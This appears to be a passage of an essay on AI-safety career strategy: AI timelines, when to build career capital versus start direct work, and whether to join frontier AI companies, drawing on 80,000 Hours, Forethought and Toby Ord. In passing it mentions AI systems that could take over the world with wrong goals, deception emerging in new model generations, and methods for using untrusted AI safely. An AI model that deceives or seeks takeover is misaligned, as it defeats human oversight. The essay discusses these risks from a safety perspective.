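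He also admits that the threefold multiplier may be totally wrong. The multiplier matters a lot, because the degree stops being worthwhile once early work counts more than 1.2 times as much as later work. Anyone who thinks the early years are even modestly more valuable should agree with Levin about this degree, though one that doubled or tripled what a person could do might still be worthwhile.

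### Early leverage and later ability

Todd set out both sides in a conversation for 80,000 Hours' podcast that its host, Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), recorded on 7 May. He plans around three scenarios:

- People at the frontier AI companies are right, and they automate AI research within a couple of years. AGI might follow between 2028 and 2030.
- They are broadly right but too optimistic, and bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay an automated researcher until the early 2030s.
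- Current methods stop improving and more computing power becomes too expensive, leading to a plateau that could last several decades.

One view is that people should act as if the first scenario is true. The world would be least prepared in that case, so each person's work would count for more, and anyone who turned out to be wrong could usually change course later. The opposing view is that betting on the second scenario could be better for someone like a new college student, despite the risk of being too late. That student might not even have graduated by 2029, but Todd said that after ten years of working up through government, the same person might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much.

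Todd's compromise is to plan for a date somewhat later than the shortest scenario. A person's ability rises over time while the leverage of AI work falls, and he put the best year "where those two cross". Taken literally, a crossing point has no special meaning, because ability and leverage have different units and a change of scale would move it. What a person achieves in a given year depends on the two multiplied together:

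Impact in a year = ability × leverage

This product peaks when the percentage rise in ability offsets the percentage fall in leverage. If leverage falls by 15% a year, the best year comes when the person's growth in ability slows to about 18% a year, since 1.18 × 0.85 is about 1.

A tenfold improvement over ten years averages 26% a year, so on these figures the student should keep building career capital. But a typical American worker's earnings grow by only about 3% a year between 25 and 34, which is far too slow to justify waiting. Waiting therefore makes sense only if preparation opens up a much more influential role, rather than bringing ordinary improvement in a job.

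Todd's figure of 10 to 100 times is a guess, and it describes someone who reached an influential position, which many people who spend ten years in government don't. A junior official can also work on AI policy during those ten years, so they aren't a detour in the usual sense. The comparison supports choosing a career that rewards experience more clearly than it supports staying in education.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also questions whether early work always counts for more. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), it compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It roughly estimates that, provided AI doesn't take over, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, because a slower transition makes it easier to prevent a few people from seizing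 power. If so, someone preparing for the 2027 case would need to reduce the risk of AI takeover by 30% to 50% more than someone preparing for the 2035 case to do as much good, before considering how likely each case is.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, and should focus on short timelines. Todd also thinks established people should concentrate on the short scenarios, and younger people on the medium ones. Forethought expects work on making the future better if humans stay in control, such as preventing coups that use AI, to have the most leverage more than ten years from now, so a student interested in that work has more reason to prepare first.

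The philosopher Toby Ord argues for long-term investments. In 2014, he argued that work on improving oneself, growing a field and choosing its direction is most valuable when done early. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. Given this uncertainty, he thinks a PhD, a major career change or a new organisation can still be an excellent bet for the right person. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI was too close. He now says there was time for it to make a difference.

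In the most prominent EA Forum reply to *Broad Timelines*, a commenter accepts much of this but still advises most people to focus on short timelines. They put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They also expect work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, but work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI arrives sooner. This is a good reason for someone with a job offer to start now, but it is less helpful to people who can't yet get hired, because they are choosing between ways of preparing.

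### How 80,000 Hours raised the bar

In February 2024, 80,000 Hours wrote that whether someone should do a PhD in machine learning "doesn't depend (much)" on their AI timelines. It argued that a few jobs have far more impact than the rest, and that building career capital is one of the main ways to get them.

This claim is hard to accept as it stands, because under the break-even condition, shortening the horizon from thirty years to ten raises the gain needed from 20% to 100%. It is easier to defend as advice about what to consider first. Students vary enormously in how well a PhD suits them, and some do valuable safety research during it. For many, the quality of their supervisor could matter more than a few years' difference in timelines.

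In 2025, 80,000 Hours changed its strategy to focus on helping the transition to AGI go well. It considered AGI by 2030 plausible, which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also believed there was still time to influence AI before laws and norms became fixed. It suggested that readers check whether their plans fit their own estimates of when AGI would arrive, and consider shortening the time before their work had an effect.

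One reader objected that if AI was about to transform the world, the world needed people who had already spent their careers on nuclear risks or biosecurity, whether or not those people believed in short timelines. 80,000 Hours largely agreed. Short timelines make existing expertise more valuable because people have little time to build more.

By May 2026, Todd was telling readers who expected AI to change everything within five years that their bar for delaying impact should be "a lot higher". He still saw a role for career capital. The most important moments may come when companies deploy very advanced systems or governments sign treaties, so he advised people to get into the best possible position before then. He said people who build movements have more reason to hurry, because their recruits go on to recruit others. For research on making AI systems safe, he said the total completed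 before AGI matters most.

The forecasts Todd was hearing by then help explain the higher bar. On 80,000 Hours' podcast, he said many of the forecasters with the best records saw about a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd thought the length of tasks AI can do was growing perhaps as much as eightfold a year. These forecasts are about when AI will automate its own development, and governments may make their main decisions later, so someone preparing for technical research should probably assume a shorter horizon than someone preparing for policy.

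Some people now advise against long study altogether. *Multiplier* used a master's as its example, but *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, an EA Forum post, makes a broader case. It argues that academics can't do some important research because they have little computing power and no inside access to the most advanced models. Feedback is also slow, since a project can take months or years and a student may meet their supervisor only occasionally. These objections apply even to someone with long timelines, but they matter less for research that needs few resources or for jobs that require a doctorate.

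### Getting in within three months

Much of the conflict between building skills first and starting AI-safety work now disappears if preparation can be short. Daniel Ziegler could already program when he left college and wanted to do technical research on AI safety. He emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how to enter the field. Ziegler and a housemate then spent six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error. They read 20 to 30 important papers and practised writing the main algorithms. Ziegler got a job as a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. Over five years, six weeks of study has to raise a person's output by only about 2% to make up for the time spent.

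On the podcast, Todd described a similar route that takes about three months. A newcomer takes a crash course in the main problems and organisations, then picks a broad kind of work, such as research, policy, communications or operations. They talk to as many people in the field as they can and ask what would best prepare them for a particular job in three months. They apply widely for jobs and fellowships and use any spare time to produce a piece of work they can show employers.

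The route has worked for people without a technical background. Rashida Polk had been a nurse for eight years when she became interested in preventing pandemics. She joined the Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into technology policy, and in under two years was working on US Senate hearings about the origins of COVID-19. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes an engineer who expected to need a few years to build skills and connections, but found a job three months after leaving their old one.

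These are all success stories, and the engineer warns that theirs may not apply to anyone else. Todd acknowledged that many of the jobs are very competitive. Even so, trying first can make sense at fairly poor odds. Suppose someone tries for a job for three months and, if that fails, takes a two-year course leading to the same job. The attempt takes three months and saves two years if it succeeds, so it reduces the expected delay compared with starting the course immediately if the chance of success is better than 1 in 8.

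Todd recommended that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill wherever they can, whether at a start-up, in government or by working on a different problem. They can also donate, or help from their current job.

### Losing the motive while waiting

People who prepare for years may stop wanting to do the work they were preparing for. In its 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours said that informal polls suggested the annual risk of giving up on having an impact "might be quite high", though it gave no figure. If that risk were 5 percentage points higher for a PhD student than for someone already in direct work, the student would be only about 77% as likely to still want to do the work after five years. Over a ten-year horizon, a five-year PhD would then have to raise their annual output by about 158% to match starting direct work immediately, compared with 100% if the risks were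 equal.

80,000 Hours' *Should I help now or later?* (2015) recommended doing some good straight away, even for people who planned to do most of it later, so that they didn't burn out or lose the habit. Todd's 2026 version of this advice is to attend conferences, volunteer or give away 1% of income. Someone earning £30,000 would give £300 a year, a small amount if it makes them even slightly more likely to return to the work.

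## Frontier AI companies as a place to build career capital

Daniel Ziegler's six weeks of study led to a job at OpenAI, one of the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Such a job can be both direct work and a source of career capital. It can also speed up development of the technology whose risks the person wants to reduce, so 80,000 Hours attaches many conditions to its advice.

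### How the advice changed

In its 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours suggested working at top AI labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind, ideally in safety or policy, to learn about AI research, meet researchers and gain good back-up options. It added that "we don't recommend taking harmful roles to gain career capital", but noted that some experts disagreed.

80,000 Hours' June 2023 review *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* went into more detail. Its listed advantages included "many roles" with high potential to reduce risk and a chance to shape the company's approach to governance.

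In autumn 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. In spring 2024, several senior people resigned from the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. The team had reportedly not received the computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised, and OpenAI dissolved the team after the resignations.

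That August, 80,000 Hours published a substantially revised review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Koehler (2024) announced it under the same title and explained that the year's events had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs. The review's verdict is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours changed "many roles" to "some roles", and now says that hoping to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. But both versions rate the companies "among the best and most robust ways to gain AI-specific career capital".

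In its May 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours called working at a frontier AI company "a more difficult question" and pointed readers first to start-ups that use existing AI to solve important problems. Its opinion of what people learn at frontier AI companies has barely changed since 2023, but it trusts the companies less.

80,000 Hours also discloses a connection to the industry. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the organisation's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

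### What the job adds

Skills are the most obvious gain. Employees work with the newest models, have more computing power and better experimental infrastructure than outsiders, and see how the companies make decisions. Their colleagues include many of the people who will most influence how AI develops, and the job is an impressive credential.

High pay can build runway quickly, provided the person doesn't get used to spending it. Someone who saves half their take-home pay gains a month of runway for every month they work. If their spending rises to 80% of their pay, a year's work adds only three months. The companies also pay partly in shares and often reward people for staying, at least for the first few years, so some employees stay longer than they think they should.

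The career-capital case for joining a frontier AI company depends on how much more a person would gain there than elsewhere. 80,000 Hours lists many alternatives, including the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks, academic groups and nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In May 2026, Todd said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast that he thought the companies were among the best places for technical safety research, partly because staff there can put their findings into the product. But he also named Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped pioneer methods for using AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted.

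The host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that whether researchers need access to the latest models depends on the project. New kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, can appear in a new generation of models, so people trying to correct them benefit from access to the latest one. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is still so immature that researchers can make progress on models anyone can download.

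Many people need substantial career capital before one of these companies will hire them. Bilal Chughtai left a cosmology PhD after a week. According to 80,000 Hours, he then took a job that improved his programming, studied machine learning on the side and completed a series of fellowships. He joined DeepMind to work on interpretability sooner than he would have finished the PhD. By then he had built much of his career capital elsewhere, and the new job was direct work.

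### Which jobs, and at which company

80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that could transform the world. It thinks most jobs at frontier AI companies do this, including many non-research jobs. The table summarises the August 2024 review.

| Kind of job | Likely effect | 80,000 Hours' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Reduces risk, though it can also make models more useful and so speed up progress | Often a very good option |
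| Governance and policy | Improves safety rules inside and outside the company, with a conflict of interest when the company lobbies on its own regulation | Often a good option |
| Information security | Makes it harder to steal powerful models | Probably good even at an irresponsible company |
| Capabilities research, such as building larger models | Speeds up progress most directly | Avoid without great trust in the company |
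| Sales, marketing, communications, fundraising and most operations | Helps the company grow and attract investment | Avoid without great trust in the company |

The review also treated work done after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, as less likely to speed up progress. That view now looks wrong, because a month later OpenAI released o1, much of whose improvement in reasoning came from reinforcement learning at that later stage.

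Some argue that speeding up AI development can sometimes help. If companies slow down now while the supply of computer chips keeps growing, progress might be more sudden later, when the systems are more dangerous. An unusually responsible company might also keep less careful ones from taking the lead, but this second argument applies only if someone has good reason to trust a particular company. Todd advised judging companies by their record, such as whether they kept a commitment when it was against their interests, because he found much of the reasoning about this shallow and based on "good vibes".

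80,000 Hours disputes the argument that a harmful job does no extra harm because someone else would take it. It says that a person who gets the offer would probably do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries suggest the companies are short of talent. Suppose the next candidate would have done 90% as well. The person hired would then add only a tenth of a harmful job's harm, or a tenth of a safety job's good, but would keep all the career capital in either case. So if people are easy to replace, the argument favours taking a capabilities job purely to learn.

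80,000 Hours is wary of that conclusion because people can use such reasoning to justify unethical actions. It advises readers to try hard to build the same capital elsewhere, but won't say that taking a somewhat harmful job is always wrong. This position is softer than the sentence in its 2023 guide.

### What the experts said about capabilities jobs

Before its first review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities. It published the 11 replies in *Anonymous advice*. By a rough count, five respondents were open to such jobs under certain conditions, four were opposed or sceptical by default, and two thought it depended on the project. 80,000 Hours had chosen people with a range of views, so the split is weak evidence of what the whole field thought.

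Those in favour mostly thought one junior employee makes little difference to progress and learns a lot. One said early-career people should probably take a technical job at a lab if they can get one and it fits them better than their other options. The same person thought fundraising or publicity for a lab was probably bad, because it boosts the company without teaching skills that transfer well to safety work. Another wanted safety-minded people throughout machine learning, because researchers outside safety teams will have to adopt whatever the safety teams discover.

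The opponents thought AI capabilities were already advancing faster than the knowledge needed to control them. One argued that some safety problems need many years of sequential work. If a problem would take ten years to solve even with an advanced AI to study, and humanity would survive only five years after building one, researchers would have to start well before it was built.

Part of this disagreement is about how much harm one extra capabilities researcher does. A supporter of capabilities jobs pointed out that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had about 6,000 authors in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the field. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, someone who does capabilities work for two years brings advanced AI closer by 2/6,000 of a year, or about three hours. If 1,000 people work on safety, they each lose three hours, or a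 third of a year of one person's work in total. If the newcomer then spends five years on safety research, the capabilities job makes up for this loss if it makes them just 7% more productive than a harmless job would have.

An opponent replied, in effect, that 6,000 is the wrong number, because a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress. If 300 people produce nearly all of it and the newcomer becomes one of them, the safety field loses 6.7 years of work over the same two years. To make up for that loss, the job would have to make the newcomer 133% more productive afterwards. A capabilities job is therefore easiest to defend at the start, when the person is learning most and contributing least, and becomes harder to defend with each promotion.

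### The dispute over the job board

80,000 Hours also runs a job board. In February 2024, a staff member was still defending the listing of some non-safety jobs at AI companies, arguing that they could be the best career step for some readers. After the resignations from OpenAI that spring, a critic in the effective altruism community publicly called for the board to stop listing any OpenAI jobs.

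The critic cited OpenAI's broken promise of computing power and its agreements with departing staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI had used financial pressure to make them promise not to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. The critic accepted that a few people might do good work at OpenAI, but said they would need a clear plan and a lot of knowledge of the company, and that a job board sends people there who may have neither. Others added that readers would take a listing as an endorsement despite any disclaimer, and that anyone well suited to OpenAI would already have heard of it.

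The head of the job board replied that the board lists useful jobs and doesn't endorse employers. 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety and now listed only OpenAI's security and direct safety jobs, with a link to the review. It later reworded its disclaimers. The critic still objected that a company that had misled people could also label a job "alignment" when the work was mainly improving its products.

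One commenter challenged the career-capital argument in particular, arguing that technical researchers can't learn much from a job if the company withholds the resources they need, as OpenAI reportedly did with the superalignment team. Someone considering an offer can ask current and former members of the team how much computing power it gets.

The narrower policy seems to have lasted. In August 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board showed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind. According to its entries for both companies, it included only their safety, policy and security roles. The board still listed OpenAI.

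### Character and motive

Several of the anonymous experts worried more about how the job would affect the person than about the work. 80,000 Hours quotes one who could imagine someone joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends there, and coming to think the risks were overblown without hearing an argument that would have convinced them before they joined. This expert supported taking capabilities jobs to learn only if the person kept friends who worried about AI risk and continued to read about it.

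Todd said on The Cognitive Revolution that people "become more similar" to those they work with. He thought people considering a frontier AI company should question their motives before joining, since it is very convenient to conclude that the most impactful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays well. He wanted them to have a concrete plan that they couldn't carry out equally well elsewhere. He also recommended friends who will challenge them, and written commitments about what would make them reconsider, because standards can slip gradually.

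Money may not be the main source of bias. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the funder now called Coefficient Giving to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In the discussion of his post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a commenter who holds shares that depend on Anthropic's success listed things that might bias them, including their social circle, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. They thought the shares contributed only a tiny fraction of the bias. People are poor judges of their own biases, but if the commenter is right, selling the shares or giving them away would remove only a small part of the problem. Carlsmith wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

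Some evidence suggests that insiders keep worrying about AI. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described many former colleagues as terrified by the systems they were building. They felt trapped because they thought less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, so they stayed despite their fears. Someone who writes down in advance what would make them leave therefore needs to monitor their actions as well as their beliefs.

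Todd thought much of the wider disagreement depended on how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Those who think it very likely, and see little hope in safety research, want an indefinite pause in AI development, and working at a frontier AI company does nothing to bring one about. People are keener to improve the odds from inside these companies if they think AI is coming anyway and humanity will probably survive it. He favoured having people work on both approaches.

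### Whether insiders gain influence

One argument for joining even a reckless company is that a handful of safety-minded employees could achieve a lot, because the first few precautions are the easiest to get adopted. They could also raise the alarm. Todd took this argument seriously but thought few people could fill this role. Those who disagree with their company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, and he said almost everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had left.

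80,000 Hours is more optimistic when it addresses people who already have these jobs. In *What should you do next?*, it tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI, but only one involves current employees. They raised concerns about the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. The other two examples are Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left. Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast.

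Resigning can bring influence. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to the risk of human extinction from AI surged after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned about it. The AI companies' own chief executives added to the attention by calling for a slowdown, so it is hard to judge how much of it was due to Coxon. Others had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time some of Anthropic's key employees openly agreed, without resigning, that the industry might be rushing into disaster, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Coxon's warning may have drawn more attention because employees who stayed supported it.

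Insiders can also suddenly lose their position, and the influence that comes with it, if their employer fires them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. This one disputed case can't establish OpenAI's motive or how often such dismissals happen.

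Skills, contacts and reputation are easier to take to another job. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may distrust people who have worked at these companies, especially if they still own shares. This distrust doesn't always rule them out. Leung moved to a government institute, and Joe Benton moved from Anthropic to METR. Benton wanted to show that outsiders can check the companies' work, and experience on a safety team is useful preparation for that.

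These are prominent cases, though, and 80,000 Hours' "dozens of examples" don't show what share of former employees go on to reduce risks. Some use what they learned to build more AI. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021, partly over differences about safety, and founded Anthropic, now a frontier AI company itself.
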